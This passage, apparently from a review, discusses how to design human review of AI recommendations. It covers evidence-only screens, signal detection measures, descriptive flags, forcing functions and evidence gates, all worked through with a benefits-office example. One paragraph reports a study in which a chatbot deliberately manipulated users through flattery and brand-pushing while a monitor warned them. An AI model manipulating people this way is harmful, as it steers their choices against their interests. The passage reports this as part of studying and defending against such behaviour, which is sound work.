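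Miller's example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions that lists seven possible diagnoses, with the three most likely in bold. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then select another diagnosis and compare the two.

On the benefits screen, the official would open the claim and see neither "refuse" nor the score of 82. The panel might instead show this:

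| Supports refusing | Supports paying |
|---|---|
| Bank statement shows £400 a month that is not on the form | Payslips are below the income limit |
| Tenancy agreement names a second adult | A letter in the file says that adult moved out in March |

A claim can only be paid or refused, so evidence against refusing it is evidence for paying it, and one table is enough. Each entry in the table would link to the page it came from. Before deciding, the official might ask the claimant about the £400, which could be a loan from a relative.

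### Ability and threshold

An accuracy score mixes two things: how well a person can tell cases apart, and how much evidence they want before saying yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, measures them separately. Suppose that "yes" means refusing a claim. The hit rate *H* is the share of invalid claims that the official refuses, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of valid claims that the official refuses. The function *Z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *Z*(0.5) is 0 and *Z*(0.8) is about 0.84. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

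*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

The first, *d*′, measures how well a person can tell the two kinds of claim apart. A value of 0 means they can't, and higher values are better. The second, *c*, measures how much evidence they need before saying yes. A positive value means they lean towards no and want strong evidence, while a negative value means they lean towards yes.

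| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Second official | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.72 | −0.42 |

The two officials are almost equally good at telling valid claims from invalid ones, but the second refuses claims on less evidence. Given 100 valid and 100 invalid claims, the first makes 40 errors and the second 43, but the first turns away 20 people who qualify and the second turns away 33. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar pattern in juries, where instructions about reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

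The formulas separate the two cleanly only if the evidence for both kinds of case follows normal curves with the same spread, and data from yes-or-no decisions can't confirm that it does.

Reviewers can be right to change their threshold. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a reviewer with a useful aid should need less evidence for "yes" when the aid indicates yes, and more when it doesn't. But *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews experiments in which people adjusted too little to good aids and gave too much weight to nearly worthless ones.

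"Yes" can also mean "the machine is wrong here", which is the judgment that matters in oversight. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory this way to spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs. The hit rate is then the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the underreliance rate. In the benefits office, the new screen that cut overreliance from 60% to 40% and raised underreliance from 5% to 8% would raise *d*′ from 1.39 to 1.66. The official would spot the machine's mistakes better, but total errors would still rise from 105 to 112 because right recommendations are far more common than wrong ones.

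### Equal accuracy, different thresholds

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare screens with and without a recommendation. They gave 290 adults in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each. Misleading words suggested themes that weren't there. Everyone judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without. One group worked alone, and the other four saw output from GPT-4, which the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

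| What the group saw | Threshold (*c*) compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, but no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor *d*′ differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. In the first two of these groups, the threshold also fell between the practice puzzles and the later ones, as if people were learning to rely on the recommendation. The largest drop came with an explanation, which fits Miller's complaint that explanations persuade people more than they inform them.

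When answering "yes" means accusing someone, a lower threshold for saying yes leads to more false accusations. Benk and Miller consider forensic analysts who use AI to identify suspects. If a recommendation lowers an analyst's threshold, more innocent people will come under suspicion, even though the analyst's overall accuracy looks the same. In a benefits office, more honest claimants might face a fraud investigation, and an office that tracked only accuracy would miss the increase.

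However, the experiment does not establish that this would happen. Lay participants solved word puzzles, and a false "yes" harmed nobody. People may be more careful about where they set their threshold for saying "yes" when a mistake would hurt someone else, as juries seem to be when the penalty is severe. Benk and Miller also report that participants with more task knowledge were better at telling cases apart but had similar thresholds, and conclude that experts are just as susceptible. But these participants were still lay people, and their similar overall thresholds do not show that a recommendation swayed them as much as it swayed the others.

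The gap between −0.09 and −0.19 is small given that each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so evidence alone may not differ much from a bare recommendation. The difference between evidence alone and an explained recommendation is more convincing.

It is also not obvious that the lower thresholds were worse. The baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model was 1.16, which is so cautious that people still lean towards "no" after a drop of 0.34. Suppose that *d*′ is 1. At a threshold of 1.16, a person finds about 25% of the real themes and wrongly reports about 5% of the false ones. At 0.82, they find about 37% and wrongly report about 9%. The lower threshold is an improvement if the two kinds of puzzle are equally common, but it is harmful when a false "yes" is much worse than a missed theme, as in a criminal investigation.

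### Instructions and flags

Designers can also keep the model's output on the screen but word it as a description instead of an instruction. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in a mental health emergency, and for each one chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

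One group had no AI. The others saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately biased towards calling the police for Black and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw prescriptive output, along the lines of "you should call for police help". Others saw descriptive output, where the screen either flagged the call for risk of violence or showed no flag.

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the groups of men significantly differently. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention (1.01 to 2.21). Non-experts showed similar gaps. With descriptive flags from the same model, none of these gaps was statistically significant.

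The flags prevented the disparity because people followed them less. The table shows the factor by which model output in favour of calling the police multiplied the odds that a participant would call them. A factor of 1 means the output had no influence.

| Participants | Model | Prescriptive advice | Descriptive flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 |
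| Non-experts | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Clinicians gave some weight to flags from the unbiased model, but much less than to its prescriptive advice, and non-experts gave no significant weight to flags from either model. If the unbiased model predicted violence well, showing flags instead of advice also lost much of that benefit. The experiment measured disparities between groups of men, not whether each decision was right, so it can't show whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The formats also differed in more than wording. When the model favoured medical help, the prescriptive screen gave that advice but the descriptive screen showed nothing, which may have made the flags easier to disregard.

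On the benefits screen, "refuse this claim" is prescriptive and "income on the bank statement exceeds income on the form" is descriptive. A risk score is also descriptive until an office attaches an action to it. Adam and colleagues note that some courts do this with pretrial release scores. If officials have to refuse any claim that scores above 80, a score of 82 is an instruction to refuse. For an AI agent's request to delete a folder, a screen could replace a "low risk" label with the number of files in the folder, the date of the last change and whether a backup exists.

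### Lost time and lost accuracy

In two experiments, people took longer to decide when they were given evidence instead of a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, decisions averaged 48.5 seconds with evidence only and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants who could open evidence for and against took 51.7 seconds per estimate, while those who saw only a recommendation took 41.2. A third group, which saw both a recommendation and the evidence, took 57.2 seconds. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from reading the evidence, whether or not the screen also shows a recommendation.

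The extra time did not measurably improve the estimates. Kornowicz scored them by their average squared distance from the truth, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The average scores were 0.173 with a recommendation, 0.200 without help and 0.230 with evidence on request, though these differences could be due to chance. Only 57 of the 91 people who could request evidence opened it in every round, which supports the worry that people will ignore evidence as they ignore explanations.

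An earlier experiment was more favourable. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 lay participants judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it, while another saw evidence about all three price bands and no prediction. When the model was wrong, the group without the prediction chose the same answer as the model 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group. When the model was right, they chose a different answer 24% of the time, compared with 18%. Their estimates were somewhat better overall. They also took no longer, perhaps because both groups had evidence to read.

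However, the model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that weakens its influence. Overreliance fell by 20.6 points and underreliance rose by 6.6, a ratio of about 3.1. By the rule for comparing these changes, the evidence-only screen reduces errors only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. The true limit is probably lower, because the task had more than two possible answers. Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of 20 cases, close to that limit, which might help explain why the evidence did not help in that study.

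At the benefits office, where the machine is right 90% of the time, the same changes would prevent about 21 errors per 1,000 claims and add about 59. House prices are a poor guide to benefit claims, but the office would need a much better ratio of prevented to added errors to reduce errors overall. The office also handles far more cases than Miller had in mind. It could keep recommendations for routine claims and use an evidence-only screen for appeals, or for refusals that would leave a family without income.

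### Evidence that steers

Whoever chooses the evidence can influence the decision as much as someone who states a verdict. In evaluative AI, the machine usually chooses it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that the machine generates the evidence separately from the reviewer's own analysis. For one house in the price experiment, all the evidence about a medium price was favourable, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

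Showing how much each piece of evidence counts makes this more likely. Le and colleagues calculated the weight of each piece of evidence by comparing how often it occurs when an answer is right and when it is wrong. For refusing a claim, the formula is

weight = log(share of invalid claims with this evidence / share of valid claims with this evidence)

Suppose undeclared income appears in 20% of invalid claims and 5% of valid ones. Its weight in favour of refusal is log 4, or about 1.4. If payslips below the limit appear in 30% of invalid claims and 90% of valid ones, their weight is about −1.1. The total is 0.3, so the machine's result slightly favours refusal if the two pieces of evidence are independent and both kinds of claim are equally common. An official who sees the weights can add them up, or just compare the lengths of the bars, and work out the recommendation that the screen was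 supposed to withhold.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues go further in that direction by suggesting that the machine should rank the options by the strength of the arguments for and against them. In their medical illustration, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. They regard the ranking as the system's preference and not a final decision, but unless the top options tie, a busy reviewer can simply accept the first one. Miller had warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one.

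Yin and colleagues would also let users challenge the machine by changing a weight or adding evidence, and the machine would then recalculate the ranking. An official who learned that the £400 was a loan could set its weight to zero and see whether the evidence still supported refusal. This would help when an item on the list is wrong or irrelevant, but less when the machine has left something out, because an official who relies on the list may never open the page that contains the missing evidence.

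## Delays, requests and other friction before a decision

A list of evidence helps only a reviewer who thinks about it, and people can skim a list as easily as an explanation. Other designs keep the recommendation but add a cognitive forcing function, which is friction at the moment of decision meant to make the reviewer reason rather than act on habit. It may be a wait, a button the reviewer has to press for advice, or a question the reviewer has to answer. In the best-known experiment, forcing functions cut overreliance by a quarter but did not make decisions more accurate overall. Later experiments have had mixed results.

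### From the clinic to the screen

Forcing functions come from medicine and aviation. Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to make the right one, but they recognise a familiar pattern, settle on it and fit the other facts around it. Training can warn doctors about this habit, but they have to remember the warning later, whereas a forcing function acts while they are deciding. Examples include checklists of points the doctor might have skipped, diagnostic time-outs to reconsider before treatment starts, and procedures that make the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis.

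In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted these methods to AI. They start from the theory that people reason in two ways: System 1 is fast, automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. Experts depend on System 1 as much as anyone, and it usually works well for them, but it leads to predictable mistakes. System 2 could catch many of these, but people seldom use it because it takes effort.

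On this account, reviewers form a general impression of how good the machine is and follow it accordingly, rarely weighing each recommendation on its merits. An explanation may only strengthen that impression, because its presence alone makes the machine look competent. A forcing function should interrupt the habit so that deliberate thinking (System 2) can take over.

This reasoning has two gaps, because an interrupted person may not start to think, and a person who thinks may not know enough to find the mistake. Both gaps may have mattered in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), an online randomized trial with doctors and medical students that did not involve AI. Participants solved ten short cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half the participants had to complete a checklist called SLOW, for "sure", "look,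 lacking, link", "opposite" and "worst case", before they could move on.

The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 of the ten cases and the control group 3.1 (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45). The researchers had wanted 168 participants but ended up with 76, because about three quarters of the recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers. Even so, the upper limit of the interval, 0.45 cases, is below the improvement they had hoped to detect.

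The group using the checklist took only about 11 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through. Participants may also have lacked the necessary knowledge. Only one solved the case that depended on base rates, meaning how common a condition is to begin with, and a reminder to think again does not teach anyone how to use them.

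In separate interviews, doctors and students who tried the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and seemed to reason more carefully with it. But thinking aloud itself makes people deliberate, so the checklist may have looked more effective in the interviews than it is.

### What the reviewer has to do

The simplest forcing function is a timed wait. On the benefits screen, the official would open a claim and see the recommendation only after 30 seconds. With nothing else to look at, the official may read the file, form a hypothesis and then check whether the machine's explanation supports it. Over 1,000 claims, the waits would total more than eight hours, though the official would have spent some of that time reading anyway. In Buçinca and colleagues' version, the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Officials who met the same delay on every claim would probably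 stop believing such a message.

With advice on request, officials see the recommendation only if they press a button. Unsolicited advice that contradicts a person's first idea can provoke resistance, and people who choose to see advice may read it more carefully. But if an official presses the button on every claim, it only adds a click. Officials who never press it avoid the wrong recommendations but also miss the right ones.

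In the commit-first order, people give their own answer before they see the machine's advice. Another reason to try this order, from the theory of forcing functions, is that people who have written down an answer should be curious about why the machine disagrees.

An incomplete explanation comes with the recommendation but leaves part of the reasoning to the reviewer. Next to "refuse", the benefits panel might show the income on the form and the £400 a month from the bank statement, and leave the official to add them up and compare the total with the limit. While adding them, the official might notice that the £400 comes from a relative and ask whether it is a loan. If the machine had shown the total, the official might have accepted it without looking at where the money came from.

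Most of these steps end when a timer runs out or the reviewer performs a set action, whether or not the reviewer has thought about the case. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) explores unlocking the AI only after the person has visibly engaged with the task. An official might first have to open the payslips and write a note about them. This is harder to do without thinking than waiting is, but software can detect only what the official does, not whether they have thought about it. In the space-capsule experiment, most people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it.

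### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw photographs of meals and made each meal healthier in two steps. First they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. Then they picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, again from about ten. Guessing would give the right ingredient about 10% of the time and the best full answer about 1% of the time.

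A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and what to replace it with, and it chose the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its mistakes came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. For a plate of rice and broccoli, for example, it might suggest replacing the broccoli. Anyone who looked at the photograph and knew a little about food could have caught such a mistake.

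The two ordinary screens showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other screens put a forcing function before the same explanation: a 30-second wait, a button to request the suggestion, or a first answer without help. The sixth screen had no AI. Each person used two of the six screens, picked at random.

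| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Gave the best full answer | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient to replace | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Gave the best full answer | 17% | 35% | 33% |

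Wrong AI suggestions cut correct choices of ingredient from 49% to 8%, and forcing functions recovered less than half of that loss. People would still have done much better without the AI on meals where it was wrong. With forcing functions, the share of people who followed the AI's mistake on the full answer fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance, although correct answers rose significantly.

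Over all the meals, forcing functions made no significant difference to accuracy. The published averages suggest why. If people with ordinary explanations were right 56% of the time overall and 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, they must have been right about 72% of the time when it was correct:

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

The same calculation gives 67% for forcing functions. They therefore seem to have raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, which nearly cancel out. At those rates, forcing reduces errors only if the machine is right less than about 79% of the time. In the benefits office, where it is right 90% of the time, forcing would add about 26 errors per 1,000 claims. The 5-point loss is an estimate from rounded averages and could really be close to zero, but the experiment gives no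 reason to expect that forcing will improve decisions when the machine is usually right.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another either. Fewer than 50 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a designer can't use it to choose between making people wait, having them press a button and asking for their own answer first.

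### What people thought of it

The experiment is well known for finding that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, though the average ratings show only a mild version of this trade-off. Participants rated the system as more complex when it had a forcing function (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for ordinary explanations). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. Forcing functions did not make the task feel harder, and people preferred them to having no AI.

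Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from correlations. Participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that disliking a design may go with thinking harder, but people inclined to trust machines may rate them highly and follow their mistakes whatever the screen looks like.

Reviewers at work may put up with more friction than volunteers do. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to accept friction more readily than consumers, who tend to abandon a product that makes them think. Officials can't abandon their office's software, but those who resent a step may find a way to get through it without thinking.

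### Need for cognition

Psychologists use a short questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys difficult thinking. People who score high tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing functions would mainly help these people, so they gave participants four questions from the questionnaire and divided them into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

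| | High, ordinary explanations | High, forcing | Low, ordinary explanations | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Gave the best full answer | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Both halves became significantly better at picking the right ingredient. The improvement on the full answer and the fall in overreliance when choosing the ingredient were significant only in the high half.

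Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions may widen the gap between people who like to think and people who don't. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ. On the choice of ingredient, the gains were similar, at 21 and 17 points. With ordinary explanations, the half of participants who liked thinking more had also followed the AI's mistakes much more often, while the other half more often picked some other wrong ingredient. That second half therefore had less overreliance to reduce.

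The high half liked the system less with forcing functions, even though forcing helped them at least as much as it helped the low half. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56, and their interest in frequent use fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The low half's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that people who dislike effort might accept stricter forcing functions, but they did not test any.

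*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* summarizes earlier work which found that people with a high need for cognition also gain more from explanations that come without a recommendation. An evidence-only screen might therefore, like forcing functions, give less help to people with a low need for cognition.

### Making people finish or question the reasoning

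Unlike a wait or a button, later designs direct people's attention to the machine's reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by de Jong and three colleagues, reports two experiments with partial explanations. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one.

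Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits poorly with the theory that people will think harder if they have to fill in the rest. In both tasks, a full explanation can make a mistake easy to see. For example, if the machine lists the length of every link in its path, anyone can add them up, and leaving some out only slows the check. Partial explanations might work better where full ones persuade people without helping them to check, but these experiments can't establish that. As in the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition gained more from the explanations.

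Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, the list of steps it proposes to follow. Software that writes documents or carries out tasks often shows users such a plan for approval. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes, each with a plan and a finished draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their group's forcing function, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

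One group had to choose a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. If an agent planned to clear out a project folder, for example, one assumption might be that nobody else is using the files. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "proceed".

Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference. The group without a question fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. These results show only that the assumptions question did better than another forcing function, although Ghosh and colleagues say it reduced overreliance most effectively.

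The result is harder to interpret because a statistical model of accuracy, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, exactly reversed the order of the four groups. In the model, the assumptions group came last, with odds of a right judgment less than half those of the group without a question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The effect of the tasks reversed too. People judged the plans with errors less accurately than the sound ones in the raw figures, but more accurately in the model. These reversals might mean that the analysis accidentally treated right judgments as wrong ones. In that case, the assumptions question clearly improved accuracy compared with having no question, but otherwise it made people less accurate. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the design.

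Interviews with 12 other people show more about how the questions worked. Several of them had gone straight to the draft, and the questions led them back to the plan and often to the source documents as well. Six preferred the question about assumptions and four the what-if question. One of those who disliked the what-if question said it interrupted their thinking. That is a fair complaint about any forcing function that appears when a person is already reasoning well.

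### Asking for a written reason

The most encouraging result comes from a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked students to write a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference, and a structure that did not suit a proposal. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected the suggestions one by one, and half of them also had to write down why.

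| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% |
| Decision and written reason | 41% | 86% |

Overreliance fell by 24 points and underreliance did not rise. A design that does both reduces errors however accurate the machine is, which is not true of the forcing functions in the meal experiment. However, the reasons students wrote were often superficial, and many students lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. The experiment shows that the requirement had an effect but not why. Perhaps having to write anything was enough to stop students from accepting suggestions automatically, or perhaps they took more care because a teacher might read what they wrote. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so students who became suspicious soon found that they were right, which would happen much less often in the benefits office.

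Written answers did not help in another setting. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a program that monitors chatbot conversations and warns the user when the chatbot seems to be manipulating them, for example by flattery or by pushing a brand. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices.

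Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered that to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With only 30 people in each group, the true effect of typing could be a modest benefit or a considerable harm. The students in the classroom had to justify a decision about a particular suggestion, whereas these users had to respond to a warning before they made their choice.

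### A failure in psychiatry

A larger experiment, published by Vejandla and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, found no benefit from forcing functions. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise it, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that the AI introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

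The result is a reason not to rely on the meal experiment where the stakes are higher. The descriptive flags in the crisis-line experiment by Adam and colleagues limited a biased model's influence because people followed them less, but forcing functions leave the recommendation as persuasive as before and depend on the reviewer to find something wrong with it.

A reviewer can think hard about every case and still pass on a model's bias. Suppose the model recommends calling the police slightly too often for one group of men. Calling the police may be defensible in any single ambiguous case, and the bias appears only when someone compares many cases. This might explain the failure, although the forcing functions could also have failed because people did not engage with them.

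### Why the results conflict

A forcing function has to do two things to prevent an error. It has to make the reviewer reason about a recommendation that they would otherwise have accepted, and the reasoning has to lead to a rejection. Write *o* for the overreliance rate without friction, *g* for the chance that friction gets the reviewer to reason, and *k* for the chance that a reviewer who reasons rejects the wrong recommendation. If friction has no other effect on wrong recommendations, the new rate is

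*o*′ = *o* × (1 − *g* × *k*)

In the meal experiment, overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, so *g* × *k* was about 0.25. The forcing function may have got people to reason half the time, with half of those who reasoned rejecting the mistake, or it may have got everyone to reason but helped only a quarter of them. These cases call for different remedies, because stronger friction can raise *g* but doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the error.

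Differences in *g* and *k* can explain much of the disagreement between experiments. The SLOW checklist probably had a low *g*, because people hardly slowed down, and a low *k*, because the control group solved only three cases in ten. In the meal experiment, the mistakes were visible in the photograph. In psychiatry, *k* may have been close to zero if single cases contained no sign of the bias. An incomplete explanation might both raise *g* and lower *k* by making the machine's answer harder to check.

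In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, 2023) found that overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and on how much money people could earn by being right. They suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier studies because they did not make the machine's answer much easier to check. Forcing functions could fail for the same reason. If checking a recommendation would take ten minutes, a reviewer who has to stop for 30 seconds may well wait and then accept it.

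The experiments also used different comparison conditions. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing functions with ordinary explanations, the partial-explanation studies used a group without explanations, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a warning that required a response with one that didn't. A forcing function can look good or poor depending on the alternative. Most of the groups were also small, so some of the differences between studies may be due to chance.

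De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that nearly all of this evidence comes from single short sessions. The effects may wear off with repetition. But an office can learn something about *k* before it builds anything. It can collect old claims on which the machine was wrong, remove the recommendations and ask its officials to decide them with plenty of time. If they get most of these claims right, friction could help. Otherwise, more thinking time is unlikely to help, and the office would do better to improve the file or the training.

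## Requiring the evidence to be opened, and making it quick to check

An evidence gate is a form of friction that requires the reviewer to do something with the evidence before the screen will accept a decision. A timed delay doesn't require this, since a reviewer can sit through a 30-second wait without looking at the file. Without a gate, people may seldom check the evidence. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) studied chatbots that cite their sources. People checked citations most often on ChatGPT, where the rates were only about 22% for hovering over a citation and 12% for clicking on it, though most users were satisfied with the answers.

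Designers can also arrange the evidence so that it takes little effort to check. Reviewers may then check it willingly, whereas a gate makes them open it for every case, whether or not they actually read it.

### Four kinds of gate

At the benefits office, four gates might work like this:

| Gate | What the official does | What the software records | How to pass without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
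| Locked confirm button | Opens every required document | Which pages, when and for how long | Open and close each one |
| Question about the file | Types the largest regular payment on the bank statement | The answer, and whether it is right | Search for the figure and ignore the rest |
| Supporting fact | Highlights the passage that decides the claim | The passage and its location | Highlight whatever the machine cited |
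| Item-by-item sign-off | Decides each claim separately instead of confirming a list | A decision and a time for each claim | Press the same button repeatedly |

An opened page shows access, not attention, and a minimum time per page only makes skipping slower.

A good question is harder to get past. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, contrasts "Have you reviewed this?", which a reviewer can answer by ticking a box, with a question about which access rule a code change affects and which test shows that the system still refuses unauthorised users. But somebody has to write a suitable question for each case. If the software writes it, the question will probably concern facts the software has already found, and its recommendation may be wrong because of a fact it missed. An official who looks up the £400 payment to answer a question about income could still overlook the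 letter saying that the second adult has moved out.

Naming a supporting fact helps even when the reviewer is not diligent, because a supervisor or an appeals officer can later go straight to the passage. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends something similar for software that reads financial documents. Each value would appear with the exact text it came from, its place in the source and the result of any consistency check, and the system would log the reviewer's action, the time and a reason code.

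But a reviewer can usually find a fact that supports a wrong decision. The bank statement shows £400 a month whether or not the money is a loan. Asking for the strongest fact against the decision would probably show better whether the reviewer had read the file. Jarmak also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, so the gain that Tao and colleagues found when students had to write reasons might not last in an office.

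Item-by-item sign-off does the least to make reviewers read the evidence. Its main advantage is that the records show when someone makes 50 decisions in a minute, while a single signature on a batch doesn't show how the reviewer treated each case.

Some decisions are too urgent for a gate, such as whether to approve an agent's request to disconnect a server during an attack. For these, Jarmak recommends a bypass that records who used it, why, what it covered, what evidence was available and what has to happen afterwards. Before blocking any approvals, an office can also log how often reviewers approve cases without opening the evidence.

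### When a check is worth the effort

Reviewers who get around a gate may be making a reasonable choice from their own point of view. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. People weigh, often unconsciously, the effort of checking an answer or working it out themselves against what being right is worth to them. Explanations should therefore help only where they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

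The study tested this account with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake. Participants without the highlighted path had to solve the maze to check the answer.

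Highlighting the path made no clear difference on small mazes, because they were easy to solve anyway. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction on medium mazes, but found none. When the screen gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers more often than with the highlighted line, and about as often as with no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

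Another experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an easier check. Participants chose between a suggestion without an explanation for full pay and a suggestion with one for less. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 when the explanation was a highlighted path than when it was written directions. The 100 credits were worth only ten cents, so the result shows a preference but is weak evidence of how professionals would trade effort against serious consequences.

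In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The design has little direct use, because software that can detect its own illegal move could correct it. But software can sometimes detect a conflict without being able to resolve it. Benefits software might detect that the income on the form differs from that on the bank statement, and marking the two figures would let the official investigate.

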